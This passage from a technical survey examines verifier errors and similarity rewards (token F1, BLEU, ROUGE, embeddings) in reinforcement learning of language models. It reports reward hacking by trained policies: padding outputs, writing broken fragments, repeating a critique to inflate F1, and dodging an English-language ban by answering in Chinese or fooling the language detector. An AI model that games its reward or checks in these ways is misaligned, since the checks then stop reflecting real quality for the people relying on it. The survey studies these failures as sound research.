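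Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, started instead from 226,000 mathematical answers that another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

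The abstract of *TinyV* presents the 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected responses. That share can be high even when a checker rejects few correct answers. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker rejects 10% of the correct answers and all 200 wrong ones, then 80 of the 280 rejected answers, or 29%, are correct.

In training, these rejections leave many groups without any reward. Early in Xu and colleagues' runs, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models labeled every answer wrong for 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the policy had produced at least one correct answer and learned nothing from it.

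Both teams also trained policies with a second model that rechecked the rejected answers. The scores below are averages over several mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which uses a single science benchmark.

| Policy and training questions | Rules only | Rejections rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Xu and colleagues) | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (Xu and colleagues) | 57.2 | 60.0 |
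| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general science (Huang and colleagues) | 41.4 | 45.0 |

Before training, Huang and colleagues' policy scored 41.0 in mathematics and 36.4 in science. The rules alone therefore produced 86% of the improvement in mathematics, where the checker rejected 6% of correct answers, and 58% in science, where it rejected 53%. The percentages are rough because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Rechecking also has risks. One model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned as a checker eventually accepted meaningless output.

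Nearly all of the gain in the first row comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6 to 68.7, while scores on the other three changed by about a point, up or down. But Xu and colleagues graded those three with Prime Verifier itself, so they may have missed some correct answers from the policy trained with rechecking.

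### How much of the learning signal survives

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe a simple model of checker error. Let *a* be the probability that the checker rewards a wrong answer and *b* the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference between them matters:

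$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

A perfect checker gives 1. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones gives 0.85.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which also depends on the checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the result for binary rewards. If the checker rewards a share *q* of the outputs, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by

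$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

In the river example, *a* is 0, *b* is 4/6 and *q* is 0.25, so the gap is 0.77. If every correct answer counted, the gap would be 2.31. The table gives the gap for a large group in which half the outputs are correct. Huang and colleagues measured the values of *b* in the second and third rows, but the 1% for *a* is an assumption.

| Checker | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* | Gap in average advantage |
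|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Verl, mathematics | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| Hugging Face, general science | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The science checker keeps 54% of the gap, although 1 − *a* − *b* is only 0.46, because it rewards fewer outputs. This lowers the standard deviation, which makes the advantages larger.

Correct answers become more common when the factor 1 − *a* − *b* is positive. The policy drifts when this factor is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial errors to the reward while training a policy to write code. If a checker never rewards wrong answers, *a* is zero and the factor is 1 − *b*, which can't be negative. In this model, false negatives alone can therefore slow or stop learning, but can't reverse it.

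Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a policy trained with a noisy but useful checker eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker, but the delay can be long. If the checker sometimes rejects correct outputs, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, rather than 1/*t*². Once nearly every output is correct, most of the zero rewards in a group are mistaken rejections, so a wrong output no longer stands out.

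Real training runs end while the delay still affects the scores. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments with 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. The two noisy rewards led to different scores even though the factor was the same, so the factor alone doesn't determine how well training goes.

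Small groups lose more than the formula suggests. If 10% of a policy's outputs are correct, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct output. If the checker rejects half of the correct outputs at random, the share of groups with no reward rises to 66%.

### When the checker always rejects one wording

The model gives every correct answer the same chance of rejection, *b*, but a real checker rejects particular wordings. In the river example, the average of *b* is 0.67, but *b* is 0 for "1472 km" and 1 for "1,472 kilometres". The policy can therefore lower its rejection rate by changing how it writes. As "1472 km" becomes more common, the average falls and the signal recovers. A model with a fixed *b* leaves out this change in wording and so predicts a lasting slowdown.

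In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by training two policies to add and subtract decimals. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could introduce checking errors and still measure true accuracy. In one experiment, the checker rejected any answer containing the LaTeX command that opens a displayed formula, a command the policies normally used often. The policies first stopped using the command and then learned the arithmetic, reaching about the same accuracy as with a correct checker.

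A harsher version rejected every answer in English, which at the start included nearly all correct answers. The delay was longer, but both policies got around the rule. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. Under a coin-flip model, rejecting nearly every correct answer would have left almost no signal throughout training.

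A policy can adapt like this only if it sometimes produces a form that the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if the checker rejects everything in some subject, the policy learns nothing from that subject and its accuracy there stalls. The average of *b* doesn't distinguish a checker that rejects half of the correct answers to every question from one that rejects every answer to half of the questions. With the first, the policy still learns something from every question, but with the second it learns nothing from half of them, however long training lasts.

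Outputs in the same group are also likely to share a wording, since the same policy wrote them for the same prompt. Xin looked at 24,998 groups of eight mathematical answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors within a group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with this correlation are worth

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.7$$

independent ones. Sampling more answers to the same prompt therefore does less to average out the errors than the model implies. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units. Some of it may reflect the difficulty of the prompts instead of shared wording, and Xin doesn't separate the two.

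### Convergence on the reference's form

The policy can learn a ban on English because the ban is the same for every prompt. The wording of the reference changes with each prompt and isn't shown to the policy, so the policy can learn only the conventions that many references share, such as abbreviated units, numbers without commas, bare names instead of sentences, and a typical length.

Token F1 makes the pull toward the reference's length easy to calculate. If a correct output of *c* words contains all *r* words of the reference, with no repeats, its score is

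$$\frac{2r}{c+r}.$$

For the reference "Mary Shelley", the name alone scores 1.00, a six-word sentence containing it scores 0.50, and a 20-word explanation scores 0.18. The explanation may be more useful to a reader, but a GRPO step makes it less likely whenever the group contains enough shorter correct answers. The developers of a search agent may intend this if their users want short answers.

Overlap rewards keep pushing the policy toward the reference's wording even after it has learned to answer correctly. If the scoring program treats "1,472" and "1472" as the same token, "1472 km" has a token F1 of 1.00 and "1,472 kilometres" has 0.50, so training keeps replacing the second answer with the first, although both are correct.

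Some variety may disappear even with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues treat a policy as a choice among a few kinds of answer. In their analysis, the correct kind that is most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct kinds, because the policy samples it more often and it gets more reinforcement. Suppose the policy starts out writing "1,472 kilometres" 60% of the time, "1472 km" 30% of the time and a wrong length otherwise. With a perfect checker, it would settle on "1,472 kilometres". If exact match wrongly rejects that wording and accepts only "1472 km", the policy would settle on "1472 km" instead. The analysis leaves out the drift penalty, which would preserve some of the original variety.

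The available measurements of lost variety cover formats more than phrasing. Xin cites a study in which one format came to make up over 99% of a policy's outputs under certain rewards. For BLEU and token F1, the arithmetic shows the direction of the effect, but its size in practice is less certain and probably depends on how consistent the references are. If they mix "km" and "kilometres" unpredictably, the reward gives the policy no consistent reason to prefer either.

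### Accepting more wordings

The easiest remedy is normalization, which removes differences in form before the comparison. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a few lines of code could fix most of these. The test counts rewrites that a model might rarely produce, so these acceptance rates don't carry over to training.

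In Xin's study of GRPO groups, literal string comparison agreed with the human label on 75.9% of 5,556 real model answers. Ignoring spacing and superficial differences in LaTeX raised agreement to 89.5%. Comparing the answers as numbers reached 98.2% but worked for only 31% of them. Xin deliberately included many answers on which the checkers disagreed, so agreement on ordinary outputs should be higher.

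Normalization can also create false positives. Deleting all punctuation makes "56,000" match "56000", but it also makes "1.5" match "15". One checker in Xin's audit allowed numbers to differ by one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was at least 10,000 and rejected them all below that.

Normalization can't make "Boycott" match "their nations boycotted games", so developers can list aliases, or other acceptable answers to the same question. Researchers saw the limits of such lists in open-domain question answering, where a system answers factual questions without a given source text, before those limits became a problem for training. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded answers by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* and found that string matching had underestimated every system. More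 than half of string matching's failures were answers that meant the same as a listed one.

Aliases work best for names, dates and units, which have few common forms. But a sentence with two acceptable wordings in each of five places already has 32 versions. Gupta and Joshi note that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly in one method that rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the reference answer.

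For longer texts, developers can score an output against several references and keep the best score. For the clinical trial sentence from the previous section, "The trial did not show a benefit for patients over 65", they could add a second reference, "Researchers found no benefit in patients older than 65".

| Output | Faithful? | Token F1, one reference | Token F1, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
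| Researchers found no advantage in patients older than 65. | Yes | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65. | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Researchers found benefit in patients older than 65. | No | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| The trial did show a benefit for patients over 65. | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second reference fixes the low score of the first paraphrase but not that of the other. It also raises the score of a false sentence from 0.32 to 0.94, because that sentence nearly copies the new reference. More references reduce the penalty for paraphrase, but they don't fix the negation problem, and they give the policy more sentences to copy with small errors.

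Additional references also help little if they all resemble one another. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, observed that human translators tend to stay close to the wording and sentence structure of the source text, so BLEU favors systems that do the same. They asked linguists to paraphrase the references, and BLEU scores against the paraphrases agreed better with human judgments. As a training target, a paraphrased reference should weaken the pull toward literal translation, but a policy that translates correctly in different words will still lose reward because the paraphrase is also a single wording.

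Since then, false negatives have become a problem in training as well as grading, and developers increasingly use a model to recheck answers that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which increased training compute by about 6%. Another approach keeps the checker but corrects the policy's update using an estimate of the false-negative rate, *b*. In a version that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rechecks about 10% of the rejected answers to estimate this rate. The correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with artificial rejections that depended on format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

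Some developers leave out questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with simple answers, using the same rule-based checker. This model scored 53.0 on their benchmark of hard-to-check answers, while the model trained on questions whose answers the checker often misjudged scored 58.6. Half of the benchmark came from the same collection as the harder training questions, which may explain part of the difference.

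## Style learned ahead of substance

An overlap reward rises as the policy's wording gets closer to that of the references, and most of the wording in the references carries no facts. It consists of words like "the" and "was", stock phrases, and, in longer answers, headings and lists. References for similar prompts share much of this material, so a policy can learn it from many examples and reuse it across prompts, but it has to learn each fact separately.

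### How much of the score is form

Suppose the prompt is "Who was Marie Curie?" and the reference is:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist born in Warsaw in 1867. She is best known for her work on radioactivity and was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

Six of the 34 words carry the main facts: "physicist", "chemist", "Warsaw", "1867", "radioactivity" and "Nobel". An output can get all six wrong and keep the rest:

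> Marie Curie was a painter and sculptor who was born in Vienna in 1902. She is best known for her work on portraiture, and she was the first woman to win a Turner Prize.

This shares 28 of its 34 words with the reference, so its token F1 is 0.82. A correct answer in different words gets only 0.60:

> Born in Warsaw in 1867, Marie Curie studied radioactivity as a physicist and chemist. No woman had won a Nobel Prize before her.

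The table adds the reference itself and a version of the last answer that gets the six facts wrong. The advantages are for a group with one output of each kind, scored by token F1.

| Wording | Facts | Token F1 | Advantage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | Right | 1.00 | +1.29 | 1.00 |
| Same as reference | Wrong | 0.82 | +0.53 | 0.58 |
| Different | Right | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.21 |
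| Different | Wrong | 0.39 | −1.36 | 0 |

A GRPO step on this group favors both the reference's wording and the right facts, but it favors the wording more. The average advantage is 1.82 higher for the two outputs in the reference's wording than for the other two, and only 0.84 higher for the two correct outputs than for the two wrong ones.

The imbalance grows over many prompts. If 500 training prompts ask about people, phrases like "who was born in" and "is best known for" can earn reward on hundreds of them, while Curie's birth year, "1867", may earn it on only one. The policy also has to write "1867" before training can reinforce it. If it doesn't know the year, it will rarely guess it, but it will often write "was born in".

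Facts take up a similar share of real references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the keywords that express the core facts and concepts of each reference, which made up about 15% of the text. An output that got every keyword wrong and matched everything else would have a token F1 of about 0.85.

The scoring program determines whether formatting counts. Programs that strip punctuation before computing token F1 ignore the symbols that mark bold text and headings. The BLEU program that Chang and colleagues used treats each symbol as a word, so a two-word heading in bold has six tokens, four of which are asterisks.

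Once the policy has learned the reference's form and every output in a group uses its wording, only the facts separate their scores, and GRPO gives even a one-word difference full weight. A policy should therefore learn form first and facts later, as long as it sometimes guesses the facts correctly. The shift is less complete in long answers, where the wording keeps varying.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

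A model can learn form from an overlap reward without learning to write well. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used 287,113 articles for training, with reference summaries of about 53 tokens.

After ordinary supervised training, the network trained further with ROUGE-L as the reward. It wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by taking the most probable word at every step. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other and less likely if it scored lower. Another version trained on a mixture of this objective and the supervised one. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 test articles on scales from 1 to 10.

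| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest overlap and the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, so the extra matching words didn't convey more of the important content. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also had Button finishing ahead of a rival in a race he never started. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised summary and 44.00 for the one from mixed training.

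The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why fragments can pay. An output of *c* words that shares a subsequence of *L* words with a reference of *r* words scores 2*L*/(*c* + *r*). If one more word has probability *p* of extending the match, the expected score becomes

$$\frac{2(L+p)}{c+r+1},$$

which is higher than before whenever

$$p > \frac{L}{c+r},$$

or half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a word is worth adding if it has a better than one in five chance of matching. When the policy is unsure how to continue, "the" or "in" may pass that threshold even if no complete sentence would.

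When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Their networks' ROUGE-2 scores were around 0.16, so the threshold was only 0.08.

Mixed training restored readability because the supervised part lowers the probability of word sequences that the references don't contain. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also used mixed training in all its reinforcement learning experiments to keep the summaries readable. It improved on using ROUGE as the only reward by adding one reward for important content and another for logical entailment.

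*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested ROUGE on a much stronger model, without reinforcement learning. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and the researchers selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models trained on human preferences. People then compared the selected summaries with the references. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than those selected by any of the reward models.

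Selection can only return summaries that the supervised model already writes, so broken grammar like that in the Button example probably isn't the main problem here. The quality of the references sets a limit, because a summary identical to its reference would only tie with it, for a preference rate of 50%. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time, so perfect similarity would have produced worse summaries than that policy did.

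The news references that Paulus and colleagues used had a similar weakness. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary at 5.54. In the 20 comparisons where the article's opening scored at least three points higher, 13 references omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A policy can still learn how such references are phrased, but it can't get the missing information from the article.

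ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched them 62% of the time, but they also had a stylistic bias, toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

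### What imitation teaches

The best-known evidence that models learn style without substance comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

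On tests of knowledge, factual question answering and programming, however, the models did no better than before training on ChatGPT's answers, and more training data left their scores flat or lowered them. In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and an imitation model how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

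Imitation could teach substance when the training data covered it. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the factual test. Its accuracy on that test rose well above the original model's and approached ChatGPT's. So the failure came from using a broad sample of conversations to teach a model facts it hadn't learned in its original training.

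These results show what imitation teaches, and they apply only partly to similarity rewards. Supervised fine-tuning gives more weight to words the model predicts poorly, because its loss for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. Each word of a stock phrase predicted at 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss, while a birth year predicted at 1% adds 4.6. Token F1 gives every matched word the same credit, however predictable it was. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a year that the policy would never have written, which a reward cannot reinforce. Both differences should make facts harder to learn from an overlap reward.

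A similarity reward gives a model less incentive than supervised fine-tuning does to invent details that seldom match the reference. Fine-tuning trains the model to state details whether or not it knows them, whereas the reward gives credit only for details that match.

The crowdworkers liked confident, well-organized answers and missed the errors, so a favorable comparison by people without expertise isn't good evidence that either method has taught a model more than style.

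### Habits of models trained on BLEU

Chang and colleagues' experiments with BLEU test more directly what a similarity reward teaches a modern model. Their models did well on instruction-following benchmarks, and their style changed in several directions. The table shows averages over four benchmarks. Repetition is the average share of one- to four-word phrases that repeat within an answer, and formatting is the share of answers with any headings, bold text or similar markup.

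| Model | Training | Tokens per answer | Repetition | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 947 | 20.1% | 48.3% |
| | BLEU reward | 686 | 15.5% | 71.2% |
| | Reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Supervised | 1,260 | 22.6% | 57.8% |
| | BLEU reward | 922 | 19.5% | 70.9% |
| | Reward model | 701 | 15.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 675 | 17.4% | 42.4% |
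| | BLEU reward | 578 | 18.9% | 62.1% |
| | Reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 90.9% |

In all three cases, the model trained on BLEU wrote shorter answers than the supervised one, whereas the ROUGE experiments produced padding. BLEU's formula helps explain the shorter answers, since every unmatched word lowers precision. But reinforcement learning also cut outputs off at 512 tokens, which may have taught the models to be brief whatever the reward. Both Qwen models repeated themselves less after training on BLEU, partly because shorter texts have less room for repetition. The Llama model repeated itself slightly more, even though its answers were shorter.

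All the BLEU models used more formatting than the supervised ones, but training with the reward model increased formatting even more. So similarity rewards aren't the only rewards that lead models to use more headings and bold text.

After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way, although the word appears in under 1% of the references. After training with the reward model instead, the same two models began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency to open this way left over from Qwen's original training.

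GRPO could have caused this because it gives every token in an output the same advantage. The untrained Qwen models often failed to follow instructions at all. If the few outputs that began with "Certainly!" were more likely to answer the question, training would have reinforced the opener along with the answer. The opener would also have barely lowered the reward. In a 300-word answer to a prompt with a 300-word reference, an extra unmatched word lowers token F1 by less than 0.2% of its value, and BLEU hardly penalizes it either. The Llama versions rarely used either opener. Chang and colleagues had first trained Llama on 50,000 of the references, which may have given it other ways to begin.

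In one example from Jiang and colleagues, models were asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The supervised model correctly replied in one sentence that it had become Meta Platforms in 2021. The BLEU-trained model wrote a fluent paragraph that listed the company's products but denied that the name had changed. The model trained with a reward model also answered incorrectly.

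### Scoring content and style separately

Jiang and colleagues designed RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards) to stop common words from dominating the score. Before training, GPT-4o-mini prepares two kinds of checks for each prompt.

For content, it first lists the key points that an answer should cover. For each key point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the output and compares their order with that in the reference:

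$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}.$$

*M* is the number of key points, and $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the sequences of keywords for point *m* in the reference and the output. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. When there are several references, the program takes the best score for each key point. Jiang and colleagues used three references.

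For style, the language model writes three to six short programs that check measurable features of the reference, such as approximate length, number of paragraphs, and use of lists or bold text. Each check passes or fails, and the checks' weights add up to 1. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. Jiang and colleagues dropped prompts for which the reference itself scored below 0.7 on both.

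In the Marie Curie example, the keywords might be "physicist", "chemist", "Warsaw" and "1867" for who she was, and "radioactivity", "first woman" and "Nobel Prize" for what she achieved. The answer with six wrong facts contains only "first woman", so it gets 0 on the first key point and 1/3 on the second, for a content score of 0.17. The correct paraphrase has all four keywords of the first point but in a different order, so it gets 2/4 there and 2/3 on the second, for a score of 0.58. The false answer had the higher token F1, 0.82 to 0.60. The content score can still reward false statements, because an answer that denied Curie was a physicist would also contain the keyword "physicist".

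Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen models on 10,000 prompts and averaged their scores on five benchmarks of open-ended instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Supervised, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR narrowly beat supervised fine-tuning that used ten times as much data. Preparing the checks and extra references cost about $21, and scoring added less than 1% to the time per training step, compared with 8% for the reward model. Using BLEU as the reward did worse than supervised fine-tuning in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but Chang and colleagues had found it better than a single pass of supervised training. Jiang and colleagues trained their supervised models for three passes and chose prompts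 at random, while Chang and colleagues selected prompts on which the untrained model scored low on BLEU.

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on the smaller model:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style score | 28.3 |
| Random words as keywords | 27.0 |
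| No content score | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order | 17.8 |

Rewarding style alone raised the model's benchmark score from 9.6 to 18.1, about 40% of the full improvement, even though the style score didn't check facts or relevance. Rewarding content alone raised it to 28.3, or 87% of the full improvement. A language model graded most of the benchmarks, and such judges can favor certain styles, so the 40% may overstate how much the answers improved.

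Rewarding random keywords still led to a higher score than rewarding BLEU. The program that chose the keywords skipped the most common words, which suggests that not counting words like "the" solves part of the problem. The separate style score may also have contributed.

The training curves come closest to directly measuring the order of learning. Both scores rose at first, but the style score leveled off after about 60 steps while the content score kept rising slowly. This fits the prediction that models learn style before substance. However, this is only one run of a small model, and the style score may have leveled off sooner because its handful of pass-or-fail checks is easier to complete than the content score's list of keywords.

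### Rewards that make padding free

The worst result in the table of altered rewards came from counting what share of the keywords appeared anywhere in the output. The policy learned to write very long answers that collected as many keywords as possible, and it scored slightly lower than with no content score. This reward measures recall without precision, so an extra word raises the expected score if it has any chance of matching, because a miss carries no penalty. Under token F1 or ROUGE-L, the word's chance of matching must exceed half the current score. RLVRR's usual formula limits the problem by dividing by the length of the longer of the two keyword sequences, so repeating a keyword too often lowers the score.

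Padding can also appear when the reward compares meaning instead of words. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, critique them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Flawed critiques often accompanied 20% to 30% of the correct choices in the models they examined, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled a human expert's. Another language model extracted the points from both critiques and counted the matches.

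They first tested several versions of this measure on 49 labeled examples. The most accurate version used recall and classified critiques as sound or flawed correctly 94% of the time, but it was a poor training reward. The model trained on it wrote too many critiques to cover every point the human might have made. The training reward rose and benchmark scores fell.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also penalizes critiques that match no human critique, and gave the similarity reward only when the model had chosen the right answer. They trained another model to predict this reward for examples without human critiques. With both, accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for training on the choice alone.

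In longer runs, however, the model learned to raise its F1 by repeating the same critique. Suppose the human made two points and the model writes four critiques, only one of which matches a point. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the reward. If the model writes the matching critique four times, keeps the other three, and each copy counts as a match, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, which is enough for the full reward. BLEU's cap on repeated phrases guards against this. Wang and colleagues had to add a similar safeguard, an instruction in the scoring model's prompt to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

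## Embedding and learned-metric rewards

An embedding reward scores a text by how close its embedding is to that of the reference. Texts on the same subject have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase can receive most of the credit it would lose under an overlap reward. A false statement on the same subject also has an embedding close to the reference's, sometimes closer than that of a true statement in different words.

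### How a sentence becomes a vector

An embedding model splits a sentence into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then update each vector using the others, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan". The model then combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. Cao (2025) reports in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that this final vector has around 1,000 numbers for most smaller models and around 4,000 for most models built from large language models.

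Paraphrases land close together because of how developers train these models. The common method is contrastive learning, which Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, also use. Each training example has a sentence $q$, a text $p^+$ that should lie near it, and several texts $p^-$ that should lie further away. Training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^-)}},$$

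where sim is usually the cosine similarity multiplied by a constant, often 20.

Suppose $q$ is "The drug lowers blood pressure", a paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to it, and three $p^-$ sentences about other subjects each have a similarity of 0.20. The loss is about 0.000007, so training on this example barely changes the model. "The drug does not lower blood pressure" may have a similarity of 0.90, but the loss doesn't penalize this because the sentence is not among the $p^-$ texts. If it replaced the three unrelated sentences, the loss would be 1.31. When the $p^-$ texts are random sentences, as they often are, a model can reach a low loss by grouping texts by topic.

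The training before this stage has a similar effect. Models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites such as "rise" and "fall" occur in similar contexts. Truong and colleagues attribute models' weakness with negation to this way of learning. The standard test of embedding models doesn't correct this weakness either. According to Cao, people rate the test's sentence pairs on a scale based mainly on topic.

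### Negated sentences

Cao compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The last row of the table adds token F1, assuming the negation only inserts "not".

| Measure | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
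| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

In this example, eight of the nine embedding models put the negation closer to the original, and one scored the two sentences equally. The embeddings narrow the gap from 0.27 under token F1 to 0.12 or less. But in a GRPO group of these two sentences, even a gap of 0.03 gives the false one an advantage of +1.

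Embedding similarity can be higher for a negated sentence than for one that keeps the original meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence stating that funding "may be available" for a grant program. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This is a single example with one embedding model, SONAR. Token F1 ranks the two versions the same way, at 0.98 and 0.99, because "very well" adds two words and "not" adds one, so in this case the embedding similarity behaved much like a count of changed words.

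Cao's larger test shows how often errors like the polar bear example occur. It takes pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, negates the first sentence of each pair, and checks whether the negation or the partner is closer to the original. On average across eight current models, the negation was closer in 23% of pairs rated above 0.8 and 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. A policy that freely rewords a long reference probably produces more of the looser paraphrases found in the lower-rated group.

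Long medical answers show the same weakness. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that uses the embedding model GTE-large to compare a model's conclusion, the reference answer and the negated reference. The reference was most similar to the model's conclusion, but its own negation came second. GTE-large reached only 23.4% accuracy at deciding whether one medical text supported another, contradicted it, or did neither.

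### The numeracy gap

Numbers are harder still. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An embedding model passes if it puts the right answer closer to the question. Thirteen models passed 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The results depended on how the numbers were written:

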